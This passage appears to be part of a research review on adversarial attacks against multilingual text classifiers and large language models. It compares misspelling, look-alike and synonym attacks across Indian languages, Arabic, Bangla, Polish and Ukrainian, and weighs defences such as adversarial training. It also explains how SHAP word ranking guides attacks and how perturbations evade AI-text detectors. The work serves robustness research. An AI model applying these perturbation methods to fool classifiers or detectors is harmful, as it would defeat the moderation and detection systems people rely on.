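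The related model CANINE works with whole characters. Tao and colleagues trained it and three subword encoders using the same procedure. When 10% of the letters in English text were wrong, CANINE kept 70% of its score on the similarity task, while the subword encoders kept 49% to 55%. With 10% of the words missing, all four models kept 85% to 90%, so CANINE's advantage was specific to character errors. In a separate experiment, adding misspelled text to BERT's training raised its score under the same letter noise from 52% to 59%, a much smaller gain than CANINE's lead over the subword encoders.

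The gains in other languages look more modest. In the comparison of 14 tokenizers, the ByT5 version lost 18% of its accuracy to noise in the non-English languages, against an average of 21%. It did much better on Turkish spelling errors, losing 10% while the mBERT version lost 41%, but a single result based on 40 questions is weak evidence. The most robust model overall used TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer with an English vocabulary that limits how many ways the same word can be split. That model also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, 0.76 against an average of 0.84.

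Splitting text into bytes also makes the input longer, and *Phonemes to the Rescue* (2026) points out that the increase depends on the script, since a Latin letter takes one byte but characters in many other scripts take more. ByT5 uses 4.4 tokens for an average English word and 7.7 for a Farsi one, while mBERT uses 1.2 and 1.5. Newer designs shorten the input by grouping bytes. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes one of them, the Byte Latent Transformer, which starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict. At 8 billion parameters, it performs about as well as models with ordinary subword tokens.

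### Models that work with images of text

A second remedy is to draw the text as an image and train the model on the pixels. Replacing a letter with a look-alike then changes the model's input only slightly, even if a tokenizer would split the altered word into different pieces.

In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained two small English models of the same design, one that receives ordinary tokens and one that receives each token as a small picture. They then replaced characters at random with similar-looking ones and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With half of the characters replaced, perplexity rose from 139 to 485 for the picture model and from 269 to 79,457 for the token model. On film reviews, the picture model lost about half as much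 accuracy as the token model.

In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a larger image-based model on eight languages, none of them Indian. In an English test, it withstood look-alike character changes better than token-based models. On topic classification in 14 languages absent from its training, the best version averaged 29.9, compared with 26.2 for a token-based model trained on the same text. Both scores are low for a task with seven topics, and the image-based model did worse than the token-based one on Hindi.

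Image-based models should help less against sound-alike errors than look-alike ones. Swapping घ for ध would barely change the model's input, but swapping क (*ka*) for ख (*kha*), which sound similar but look different, would change it noticeably. In the Indian-language study, sound-alike errors did more damage than look-alike ones.

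## The two attacks compared language by language

IndicBERTv2 is the only encoder that Ghosh and colleagues attacked with both look-alike character changes and synonym substitution. On product reviews, its average accuracy was almost the same after either attack, but in most of the twelve languages the two accuracies differed widely.

| Language | Before | Random letters | Sound-alikes | Look-alikes | Synonyms |
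|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.957 | 0.198 | 0.290 | 0.343 | 0.160 |
| Bodo | 0.859 | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.301 | 0.262 |
| Odia | 0.932 | 0.200 | 0.259 | 0.463 | 0.265 |
| Gujarati | 0.943 | 0.184 | 0.268 | 0.381 | 0.269 |
| Punjabi | 0.950 | 0.176 | 0.265 | 0.422 | 0.318 |
| Assamese | 0.931 | 0.171 | 0.230 | 0.449 | 0.415 |
| Bengali | 0.955 | 0.185 | 0.256 | 0.437 | 0.513 |
| Marathi | 0.947 | 0.217 | 0.325 | 0.392 | 0.569 |
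| Kannada | 0.938 | 0.230 | 0.318 | 0.623 | 0.624 |
| Telugu | 0.948 | 0.234 | 0.279 | 0.517 | 0.673 |
| Malayalam | 0.939 | 0.262 | 0.348 | 0.595 | 0.771 |
| Tamil | 0.948 | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.622 | 0.791 |
| Average | 0.937 | 0.194 | 0.276 | 0.462 | 0.469 |

After the synonym attack, the highest and lowest accuracies across languages were 0.63 apart, compared with 0.32 for look-alikes, 0.21 for sound-alikes and 0.15 for random letters. Synonyms did the most damage only in Hindi, while random letters did the most in the other eleven languages. Synonyms were more harmful than look-alikes in six languages, less harmful in five and equally harmful in Kannada. The two attacks have similar averages because large differences in individual languages cancel out.

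A language that resists one attack doesn't necessarily resist another. Ranking the twelve languages by accuracy after each attack gives a correlation of 0.80 between synonyms and look-alikes and 0.64 between synonyms and sound-alikes. The correlation between synonyms and random letters is only 0.38, which could easily arise by chance with twelve languages.

### Reviews and sentence pairs

On the two tasks with sentence pairs, synonym substitution did less damage on average than any of the character-level attacks. The table gives IndicBERTv2's average accuracy.

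| Text changed | Before | Random letters | Sound-alikes | Look-alikes | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.937 | 0.194 | 0.276 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Paraphrase, first sentence | 0.565 | 0.114 | 0.153 | 0.198 | 0.294 |
| Paraphrase, second sentence | 0.565 | 0.090 | 0.128 | 0.168 | 0.285 |
| Inference, premise | 0.714 | 0.214 | 0.268 | 0.320 | 0.439 |
| Inference, hypothesis | 0.714 | 0.099 | 0.183 | 0.236 | 0.367 |

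The near-tie between look-alikes and synonyms on reviews may be due to how the experiment was set up. The look-alike attack had 1.25 candidates per word against IndicBERTv2 but 2.2 against MuRIL, although the reviews were the same. The two counts were close only in Gujarati. Ghosh and colleagues don't explain the difference. On sentence pairs, the look-alike attack on IndicBERTv2 had between 2.1 and 2.4 candidates per word and did clearly more damage than synonyms. With as many candidates on reviews, it would probably have done more damage there too.

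Hindi remains the exception on sentence pairs, though less clearly. In the inference task, random letters reduced Hindi accuracy to 0.185 when the attack changed the premise and 0.067 when it changed the hypothesis. Synonyms did the second most damage, reducing it to 0.200 and 0.075. In nine of the other ten languages, synonyms did the least damage of the four attacks, and in Gujarati they did as much damage as look-alikes.

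In the paraphrase task, synonyms lowered IndicBERTv2's accuracy in Hindi more than any character attack did, but its Hindi accuracy was already at chance level before the attacks. Gujarati was the only language with a reasonable starting accuracy. Random letters in the first sentence reduced that accuracy from 0.723 to 0.168, while synonyms reduced it to 0.287.

### Equal supplies of misspellings, unequal supplies of synonyms

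Accuracy after the synonym attack closely follows the number of synonyms that IndoWordNet supplied. The number of candidates for the character attacks varied much less across languages. Multiplying the candidates per word by the words per review gives the number of candidates each attack had for an average review.

| Attack | Fewest candidates per review | Most candidates per review |
|---|---|---|
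| Random letters | 103 (Assamese) | 124 (Telugu) |
| Sound-alikes | 79 (Malayalam) | 89 (Telugu) |
| Look-alikes | 23 (Bodo) | 44 (Gujarati) |
| Synonyms | 23 (Tamil) | 325 (Hindi) |

Misspellings are spread evenly across languages because languages with longer words use fewer words per review, and the two differences nearly cancel out. The random-letter attack therefore compares languages more fairly than the synonym attack, and the differences between languages are much smaller under it. After the random-letter attack, average accuracy is 0.222 in the four Dravidian languages and 0.190 in the seven Indo-Aryan ones, a gap of 3 percentage points. The gap is 5 points for sound-alikes, 18 for look-alikes and 36 for synonyms.

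The number of candidates doesn't explain the 18-point gap for look-alikes. Tamil and Punjabi reviews both had about 28 look-alike candidates, yet accuracy fell to 0.622 in Tamil and 0.422 in Punjabi. The lists of similar letters may explain part of the gap. The Tamil list has seven pairs, three of which replace a letter with a digit, while the list for Devanagari has 17 groups of letters. The Tamil attack may therefore have had many candidates for a few words and none for the rest.

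The attacks on Assamese reviews allow a nearly equal comparison, since they had 3.38 synonyms and 3.37 sound-alike misspellings per word. The synonyms overturned 55% of the correct answers and the sound-alikes 75%. In Gujarati, the two attacks did the same damage, but the synonym attack had twice as many candidates.

In all twelve languages, a single sound-alike is more likely than a single synonym to overturn a correct answer under the crude model. The chance ranges from 1.2% to 2.1% for sound-alikes and from 0.5% to 1.8% for synonyms. Two likely reasons are that misspellings break tokens and that they can also affect grammatical words.

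In Hindi, the synonym attack had 325 synonyms per review, while the character-level attack had 113 random misspellings. The synonym attack did slightly more damage, but it needed almost all of the extra options to do so.

### Word length, word endings and training text

Across the twelve languages in Ghosh and colleagues' figures, word length correlates more strongly with accuracy after synonyms (rank correlation 0.73) than after look-alikes (0.67), sound-alikes (0.52) or random letters (0.34). If long words were the main reason Dravidian languages resist character changes, as Ghosh and colleagues suggest, the correlation should be strongest after character changes and weak after synonyms.

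A better explanation for the synonym results is that languages with long words also have many word forms that the attack couldn't look up. Bengali and Punjabi illustrate this, and their word lengths don't differ as much. The Bengali WordNet has more synsets than the Punjabi one, yet the attack found 2.1 candidates per word in Bengali and 3.9 in Punjabi. In the news and Wikipedia text collected for *AI4Bharat-IndicNLP Corpus* (2020), 100 million words of Bengali include 1.59 million distinct forms, while 179 million words of Punjabi include only 0.59 million. Some of these forms are names and misspellings, but inflection probably accounts for much of the difference. If so, an attacker with a lemmatiser would do more damage in heavily inflected languages.

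The amount of training text in a language seems to matter more for misspellings than for synonyms. The rank correlation between accuracy and the amount of text that Doddapaneni and colleagues report for IndicBERTv2 is 0.52 after random-letter attacks and 0.51 after sound-alike attacks, but close to zero after look-alike and synonym attacks. An encoder that has seen a word many times may recognise it more easily when one letter is wrong.

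The evidence for this is weak, since the correlation for random letters falls to 0.38 without Bodo. Bodo has by far the least training text and the lowest accuracy after every character attack. Its accuracy was also the lowest before the attacks, but random letters made 87% of its correct answers wrong, the highest share in any language. Hindi has more than six times as much training text as any other language but is only average under random letters, so extra text may stop helping beyond a certain amount.

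### Tamil is not robust to random letters

IndicBERTv2's accuracy in Tamil was the highest of any language after synonym substitution and nearly the highest after look-alike substitution. But random letters reduced it to 0.161, compared with 0.198 in Hindi, and only Bodo was lower. The model is therefore not generally robust in Tamil. It did well against synonyms when there was barely one available per word, and against sound-alikes when the attack could change very few consonants.

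How Tamil compares with Hindi depends on the encoder and the task. After the random-letter attack, MuRIL (0.125 against 0.101), XLM-R (0.138 against 0.113) and mBERT (0.103 against 0.042) kept slightly more accuracy in Tamil than in Hindi, as did IndicBERTv2 on the inference task. All these differences are small, so the encoders seem about equally fragile to this attack in the two languages. With synonyms, Tamil was ahead of Hindi by 0.63.

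The evidence for real robustness is stronger in Malayalam. Accuracy fell proportionally less there than in any other language under attacks with random letters and with sound-alikes. IndicBERTv2 also had its best results in Malayalam on inference premises with random letters. Still, the attack overturned 72% of the correct answers on Malayalam reviews.

### Is the comparison fair?

The synonym attack changed fewer words than the character attacks but used more queries. The table gives averages for reviews, with the loss in accuracy divided by the share of words changed.

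| | Random letters | Sound-alikes | Look-alikes | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 17.0% | 17.8% | 17.1% | 11.3% |
| Queries per review | 43.8 | 39.2 | 28.9 | 48.8 |
| Points lost per 1% of words changed | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

By this last measure, synonyms are nearly as harmful as random letters and more harmful than look-alikes. But the synonym attack made a larger change to each word, because a synonym replaces the whole word while a misspelling changes one letter in about six. The averages may also combine successful and failed attacks, which would distort the comparison because the attacks failed at different rates.

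The attack that used more queries also varied by language, though the averages don't show this. The synonym attack used more queries per review than the random-letter attack in Hindi (98.5 compared with 50.8) but fewer in Tamil (27.5 compared with 41.3). A limit of 40 queries would therefore have restricted the synonym attack more than the random-letter attack in Hindi, and the reverse in Tamil.

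Similarity scores do not allow a fair comparison of the attacks either, because chrF gives higher scores to misspellings and LaBSE tends to give higher scores to synonyms. The same threshold of 0.6 can therefore be strict for one attack and lenient for the other.

Human ratings are a better basis for comparison, but Ghosh and colleagues collected them only for Hindi and Bengali. In Hindi, raters agreed with the official label about equally often after all four attacks. In Bengali, they agreed least often after the random-letter attack, which also did the most damage.

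The table extends the earlier estimate for Hindi synonyms to all four attacks. It gives the highest accuracy consistent with the ratings, assuming that in every disagreement the attack changed the correct label and the classifier predicted the new one.

| Attack | Hindi, measured | Hindi, highest | Bengali, measured | Bengali, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0.198 | 0.34 | 0.185 | 0.51 |
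| Sound-alikes | 0.290 | 0.39 | 0.256 | 0.44 |
| Look-alikes | 0.343 | 0.48 | 0.437 | 0.64 |
| Synonyms | 0.160 | 0.28 | 0.513 | 0.69 |

Synonyms remain the most harmful attack in Hindi and the least harmful in Bengali. In Bengali, sound-alikes replace random letters as the most harmful attack, although raters heard the sound-alike reviews instead of reading them. With 50 reviews per attack, differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

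### A matched comparison

A fairer experiment would use both attacks on the same words in the same texts. It would include only words that have both a suitable synonym and a plausible misspelling, which would exclude most grammatical words. Each word would get the same number of candidate synonyms and misspellings, perhaps three of each. Both attacks would have the same limits on changed words and queries.

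Reporting accuracy after one, two and three changed words, as well as at the end of the attack, would help distinguish attacks that need a single change from those that need five. A control run with randomly chosen candidates would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the search.

Native speakers would need to read both sets of altered texts under the same conditions and judge whether the label still fits and whether they notice a change. The experimenter can't make the two attacks equal in every respect, because a misspelled word is visibly wrong but its meaning is clear, while a synonym may be correct Hindi but change the meaning slightly. Reporting the two ratings separately would at least let readers decide which kind of failure matters for their purpose.

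Few Tamil words would qualify with the synonyms that IndoWordNet returned. A lemmatiser would let more qualify, but the results would still cover a smaller share of the text in Tamil than in Hindi.

### Arabic models fail in different ways

Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, tested both levels of attack on three models trained for Arabic (AraBERT, MARBERT and CaMeLBERT) and two multilingual models (mBERT and XLM-T). They fine-tuned all five to classify tweets as positive or negative, using about 14,700 tweets for training and 1,080 for testing.

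Three attacks on Arabic text change characters. One adds the optional marks for short vowels, another swaps letters that differ only by a dot, and the third imitates the spellings of other dialects. These attacks don't rank words by importance, but two word-level attacks do, using SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. One word-level attack replaces the most important words with suggestions from AraBERT's own masked language model. In an example about a friend who consoles you in hard times, it changed the Arabic word for "friend" to one for "companion". The other replaces conjunctions and similar connecting words.

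| Model | Before | Vowel marks | Look-alikes | Dialect spellings | AraBERT's words | Connecting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 91% | 81% | 36% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 97% | 60% | 97.5% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 64% | 71% | 73.5% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 65% | 48% | 83% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 80% | 50% | 55% |

Whether character-level or word-level attacks did more harm depended on the model. Vowel marks and look-alike characters almost completely defeated AraBERT, but it withstood its own word suggestions better than any other model. XLM-T and MARBERT were more vulnerable to replaced words than to altered characters. Both were trained on many tweets, and Alajmi and colleagues suggest that this noisy text helped MARBERT cope with unusual characters. It evidently didn't help either model cope with replaced words.

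AraBERT's good result with replaced words may be partly due to how the attack works. AraBERT supplied the replacements, so they were words to which it already assigned a high probability in that position. They may therefore cause fewer errors in a classifier built on AraBERT than in other classifiers.

The Arabic attacks are even less evenly matched than the Indian-language ones. In the texts that fooled XLM-T, replacing words altered about 82% of the characters, compared with 33% for vowel marks. For every model, the average cosine similarity between the texts with replaced words and their originals was below 40%, so many of the replacements are probably not synonyms. Alajmi and colleagues nevertheless describe the altered texts as grammatical and similar in meaning, but report no human ratings.

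A classifier guessing at random between two labels would be right about half the time, so noise alone can't explain AraBERT's 0% accuracy after the look-alike attack. The attack must have selected changes that produced the wrong answer, even though it didn't rank the words.

*IndicDetect* also tested detectors of AI-written text against both kinds of attack. It used synonym swaps and character-level changes (misspellings, alternative spellings, deleted characters and extra spaces), as well as paraphrases and inserted paragraphs. Across all the attacks combined, the detectors' performance fell most in Hindi. This is consistent with Hindi's weakness to synonym swaps, but the combined result doesn't show which attacks caused the drop.

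### Bangla models under word and sentence attacks

The Bangla benchmark destroR, by Ahmed and colleagues, tests five models against three word-replacement attacks and two sentence-level attacks, but no character-level attack. Two of the word-replacement attacks are the English methods TextFooler and BAE, and the third swaps in words suggested by XLM-R. One sentence-level attack paraphrases whole sentences, and the other translates them into English and back. The test data are four collections of social media posts, comments and news, each with about 2,000 to 35,000 texts labeled positive, negative or neutral.

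Its results can still be compared, cautiously, with the Bengali results from the Indian-language study, since both studies tested MuRIL, XLM-R and IndicBERTv2.

| Encoder | Random letters | Sound-alikes | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL | 86% | 78% | 21% | 40% |
| XLM-R | 82% | 73% | 30% | 51% |
| IndicBERTv2 | 81% | 73% | 33% | 58% |

The figures are attack success rates, and those for the two character attacks are calculated from the accuracies that Ghosh and colleagues report. Of the three models, MuRIL was the easiest to fool with misspellings and the hardest to fool with replaced words. The columns can't be compared fairly, because the texts differ and the destroR models had already gone through adversarial training. The order within each column is more meaningful. As with the Arabic models, the results suggest that robustness to misspellings is separate from robustness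 to replaced words, and that a model chosen for one may be poor at the other.

### Spelling correction and its limits

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a Hindi review that says "This is the worst book ever" using the word *bekaar* ("useless"). Replacing *ba* with the similar-looking *va* gives *vekaar*, which changed the classifier's answer from 99% negative to 88% positive. A Hindi spell checker could restore *bekaar*, but it would find nothing to correct in a real synonym. Wang and Wang give this difference as a reason to develop separate defences against synonym attacks.

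Simple rules can undo or detect some character changes without a dictionary. The attack that reduced AraBERT's accuracy to 2% added vowel marks to Arabic tweets that originally had none, so a program that deletes the marks would restore the tweets exactly. In a Gujarati sentence, the look-alike attack replaced a letter in the word for "warm" with the digit 2. A rule that flags digits inside words would catch this.

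Spell checking fails when the misspelling is itself a word, as when Hindi *pal* becomes *phal*. It may also work poorly in languages such as Tamil and Malayalam, where a dictionary can't list every inflected form and the checker might change valid words. Dialect spellings and names cause similar problems. Defenders in these languages lack the same tools that attackers need to find synonyms.

A grammar checker could catch some synonyms with the wrong ending, but it can't recover the original word.

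### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training can address both attacks, because developers can add misspelled texts to the training data as easily as texts with synonyms. Alajmi and colleagues tried it on all five Arabic models. The table shows averages across the models, which were 94% before any attack.

| Attack | Accuracy before the training | Accuracy after it | Share of the loss recovered |
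|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel marks | 44% | 55% | 23% |
| Look-alikes | 45% | 56% | 23% |
| Dialect spellings | 79% | 88% | 58% |
| AraBERT's words | 62% | 81% | 61% |
| Connecting words | 69% | 78% | 38% |

The training helped much more against AraBERT's substitute words than against vowel marks or look-alike characters. Accuracy on unaltered tweets fell by 1% to 2%, and training took 25% to 40% longer. Alajmi and colleagues don't say whether they generated new altered texts to attack the retrained models. If they reused the earlier texts, a new attack would probably reveal more weaknesses.

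For Bangla, Ahmed and colleagues compared three kinds of adversarial training, which added paraphrased texts, back-translated texts, or altered texts from every attack. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five models and four collections.

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
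| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| XLM-R's words | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Training on all the attacks gave the best or equal best result in every row, but it improved on training with paraphrases alone by less than five percentage points. Even after this training, BAE changed the average model's answer more than half the time. Since BAE's replacements can change the meaning and nobody checked them, some of those new answers may have been correct.

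The table includes no models without adversarial training, so it can't show how much the training helped overall. An earlier experiment in the same paper allows a rough comparison. Paraphrases fooled an ordinary BanglaBERT classifier 13% of the time, and back-translation fooled it 14% to 18% of the time. After adversarial training, the rates were 16% and 23%. The experiments used different texts, so the higher rates don't mean that training made the model worse, but they show no sign of a large benefit. Only the attack with XLM-R's words became much less successful, falling from between 26% and 31% to almost zero.

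### Random synonyms as a defence

In 2020, Wang and Wang proposed a different way to use altered texts. Their method, Random Substitution Encoding, replaces some words with random synonyms each time the model reads a training text. It picks the share of words to replace, then the words, then a synonym for each. The label stays the same, so over many rounds the model learns to give one answer to many versions of a text. The method also replaces random words in every text the finished classifier receives.

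They compared it with ordinary adversarial training on English texts. The table shows the accuracy of one of their three networks under PWWS.

| Texts | No defence | Adversarial training | Random substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 13.5% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| News, four topics | 67.5% | 77.1% | 89.9% |
| Questions, ten topics | 28.8% | 26.8% | 62.6% |

Without an attack, random substitution changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point on all three collections. Adversarial training did poorly, perhaps because it added a fixed set of altered texts equal to only 10% of the training data. PWWS could still find synonyms that the model had not seen in those positions.

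Part of the benefit may come from the defence's randomness. Because it changes words at random, the same query can return a different probability each time, and a greedy attack may choose synonyms based on this noise rather than their real effect. An attacker could submit each version several times and average the probabilities. The attacks in the experiment didn't do this, so the results may overstate the protection against someone who knows how the defence works.

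The defence also needs a good supply of synonyms. With barely one candidate per word, IndoWordNet would give a Tamil classifier little variety to learn from. That might be enough against an attacker who uses the same WordNet, but not against one who takes candidates from word vectors or a language model. Random misspellings are much easier to produce in any script and don't require a WordNet, but training a Tamil classifier on them would mainly protect it against character-level attacks.

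## Synonyms and typing errors in large language models

The classifiers in the earlier experiments return a probability for every label, but a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, usually returns only text. The user writes a prompt that describes the task and may include a few solved examples, and the model replies with a label such as "negative" or "four stars".

Without probabilities, a greedy attack has little information about which substitutions help. In the invented review of the dull story, replacing "dull" with "slow" lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.94 to 0.71, so the attacker knew that the change had helped. A chatbot would have answered "negative" both times. Some providers reveal probabilities, and anyone who runs an open model can read them, but a search still takes a lot of computation because a large model needs far more per query than BERT.

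Researchers therefore use a smaller model to find the important words, or they run the whole attack against the smaller model and test whether the successful examples also fool the large one. Neither method adapts to the large model's answers, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage than these tests show.

### Finding important words with a stand-in model

Chrabąszcz and colleagues attacked three large language models in Polish, using a small classifier as a stand-in to save the memory and time that scoring words on a large model would take. The method also suits models whose probabilities are unavailable. For each task, they fine-tuned an encoder called Polish RoBERTa and scored the words with SHAP.

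SHAP corrects a weakness of deleting one word at a time, which can miss words that duplicate each other. Suppose a classifier gives "A dull and boring film" a 0.95 probability of being negative, 0.90 if one of the adjectives is missing and 0.50 if both are. Deleting either adjective lowers the probability by only 0.05, so both look unimportant. SHAP instead averages a word's effect over all the combinations of other words that might be present:

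$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $f(S)$ is the probability when only the words in $S$ are visible, and the fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the words could appear. In the example, adding "dull" raises the probability by 0.40 without "boring" and by 0.05 with it, so "dull" scores 0.225. Calculating the scores exactly for a 20-word text would take about a million runs, so in practice SHAP estimates them from a sample.

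The classifier reads subword tokens, so Chrabąszcz and colleagues scored each word by averaging the SHAP scores of its tokens. SHAP scores are additive, so summing them would have given the word's whole contribution. Averaging may understate the contribution of long words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces.

The scores identified words that mattered. Keyboard errors in the ten highest-scoring words turned 24.9% of the stand-in's own correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 13.5% for a simpler score based on gradients. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the simpler score did about as well as choosing words at random.

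### Ten changes to Polish texts

They tested ten kinds of change. Six alter a word's characters: keyboard slips, scanning errors, and random insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps. A seventh removes diacritics. They call the other three word-level changes, but only one of these substitutes a different word, a related one from the Polish WordNet. The other two put a space inside a word or introduce a common Polish spelling mistake, such as *ż* for *rz*.

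The attack changed between one and ten of the highest-scoring words in each text. Three models from 2023 or 2024 then received the changed texts without any solved examples. They were Bielik 7B, which is a Polish model, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The last three columns of the table give attack success rates, averaged over the number of words changed.

| Texts | Model | Accuracy before | Lost diacritics | Keyboard errors | WordNet words |
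|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | Bielik | 54% | 14.5% | 28.5% | 18.2% |
| Contract clauses | Mistral | 54% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 2.2% |
| Contract clauses | Llama | 45% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 23.9% |
| Product reviews | Bielik | 50% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 14.5% |
| Product reviews | Mistral | 49% | 2.7% | 17.5% | 10.3% |
| Product reviews | Llama | 47% | 7.5% | 34.6% | 22.1% |
| Tweets, cyberbullying | Bielik | 65% | 8.7% | 45.2% | 17.3% |
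| Tweets, cyberbullying | Mistral | 82% | 1.3% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
| Tweets, cyberbullying | Llama | 87% | 4.1% | 14.8% | 6.2% |
| Medical and hotel reviews | Bielik | 40% | 13.4% | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| Medical and hotel reviews | Mistral | 68% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Medical and hotel reviews | Llama | 69% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Product and university reviews | Bielik | 33% | 14.9% | 43.2% | 30.7% |
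| Product and university reviews | Mistral | 66% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| Product and university reviews | Llama | 67% | 3.1% | 13.7% | 7.0% |

WordNet replacements succeeded less often than keyboard errors in all 15 model-dataset pairs. They also succeeded less often than scanning errors, all four random character changes and added spaces. But they did more damage than missing diacritics in every pair, even though a missing diacritic can turn one Polish word into another, such as *kąt* ("angle") into *kat* ("executioner"). Many Poles leave out diacritics when they type online, so the models have probably seen a lot of text without them.

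The Polish study's comparison is fairer than the Indian-language study's in one respect. In the Polish study, both kinds of change started from the same ranking of words, and neither searched for the most harmful candidate. In the Indian-language study, the synonym attack in Hindi could choose the most harmful of about 11 candidates per word.

A word-level change can fail and leave the word as it was, for instance if the WordNet offers no replacement, which would lower the success rate of the WordNet changes. Some replacements are also hypernyms or other words that aren't synonyms, which may raise the success rate. Chrabąszcz and colleagues don't report how often either happened, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is the same everywhere.

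Several of the models could barely do the tasks even before the attack. The contract task has two labels, abusive and acceptable, and accuracy before the attack was between 45% and 54%, about what guessing would give. On the tweets, another Polish encoder failed to learn the task and gave every tweet the same label, which was right 86.6% of the time. Llama did no better, and Bielik and Mistral did worse. As with the Hindi paraphrases, the drops in accuracy on these texts don't show that a model lost an ability.

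Mistral and Llama did have some skill on the last two collections of reviews, where they scored 66% to 69% before the attacks. Their losses were much smaller, at 3% to 14% for keyboard errors and 1% to 7% for WordNet synonyms.

No readers checked the altered texts. The intended limit was to change about 15% of a word's letters, but in one published example, *polecam* ("I recommend") became *poleFXm*, with two of its seven letters changed. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that damaging the most important words could make key parts of a text impossible even for people to understand.

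### GPT-4o and reused Ukrainian examples

Mudryi and Ignatenko tried the other approach and reused examples from a complete attack. They took Ukrainian texts that their versions of TextFooler and BERT-Attack had altered, and kept only those that had fooled one of three fine-tuned classifiers. They then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the original and altered texts with a short prompt and three or four solved examples. Each row of the table covers 600 texts, 200 from each classifier.

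| Texts | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | TextFooler | 44.0% | 29.0% | 15.0 |
| Headlines | TextFooler | 61.8% | 61.0% | 0.8 |
| Telegram posts | TextFooler | 80.0% | 73.1% | 6.9 |
| Reviews | BERT-Attack | 28.8% | 21.0% | 7.8 |
| Headlines | BERT-Attack | 62.8% | 52.0% | 10.8 |
| Telegram posts | BERT-Attack | 72.0% | 64.2% | 7.8 |

The paper's abstract reports losses of 6.9 to 15.0 points, but that range excludes the headlines that TextFooler altered. GPT-4o lost the equivalent of five correct answers out of 600 on those headlines.

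The selection of texts makes the losses hard to interpret. Every altered text had already fooled a classifier, so a random sample of attacked texts would probably have harmed GPT-4o less. But nobody searched for the words that would mislead GPT-4o itself, and such a search would probably have harmed it more. The results mainly show that the classifiers' weaknesses carry over only in part, since GPT-4o still answered between 21% and 73% of the altered texts correctly.

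GPT-4o's results on reviews also call for caution. Most reviews in the collection have five stars, yet it gave the right rating for only 29% to 44% of the selected originals. Reviews that an attack can push from five stars to four may be borderline cases, and none of the solved examples in the prompt had a four-star rating, so GPT-4o may have had trouble separating the two ratings even before the attack. Some of its new ratings may also have been right, since many of the substitutions changed the meaning.

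### Ordinary typing errors in twelve languages

Most misspellings in prompts are accidental. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates these accidents. It places errors at random, without using any information from the model being tested, so it measures the effect of ordinary typing errors rather than the worst case an attacker could find.

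MulTypo bases its typing errors on each language's keyboard layout. It can replace a letter with its left or right neighbour on the keyboard, add a letter, drop one, or swap two letters that a typist would hit with different hands. Longer words are more likely to receive an error, but the first letter of a word never changes. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, whether they are written in digits or words, because changing one could change the correct answer.

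Speakers of 12 languages judged whether MulTypo's typing errors looked natural. In English, they accepted 10.0 of 15 sentences on average, compared with 4.8 for a simpler program that ignored the keyboard layout. MulTypo's errors also looked significantly more natural in every other language except Arabic, where the simpler program did slightly better.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from 2024 and 2025: three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, before and after training to follow instructions. The largest has 13 billion parameters. The tasks were inference between sentences, multiple-choice questions, school maths problems and translation.

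Typing errors did little harm in the inference task, where Qwen3's score hardly changed with errors equal to 10% of the number of words. In maths, its accuracy fell from about 40% to 27% when the rate reached 70%. A model can often judge how two sentences are related from the words that remain intact, but misreading one detail of a maths problem can spoil every later step. Adding more solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy but did not reduce the loss from errors.

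The next table shows how much of its score each family lost at a 10% error rate, averaged over the tasks available in that language. A negative number is a gain.

| Language | Script | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | Latin | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | Latin | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
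| Arabic | Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models cope best in languages with plenty of training data and a familiar script, especially Latin. The results for Hindi and Bengali fit this conclusion, with average losses of 9% and 11% across the three model families, compared with 2% to 4% for English, German and French. But the average loss in Greek was no larger than in German, and Qwen3 lost more in English than in Russian. The tasks also differ between languages. Greek, for example, has no maths problems, which may be why it looks so robust.

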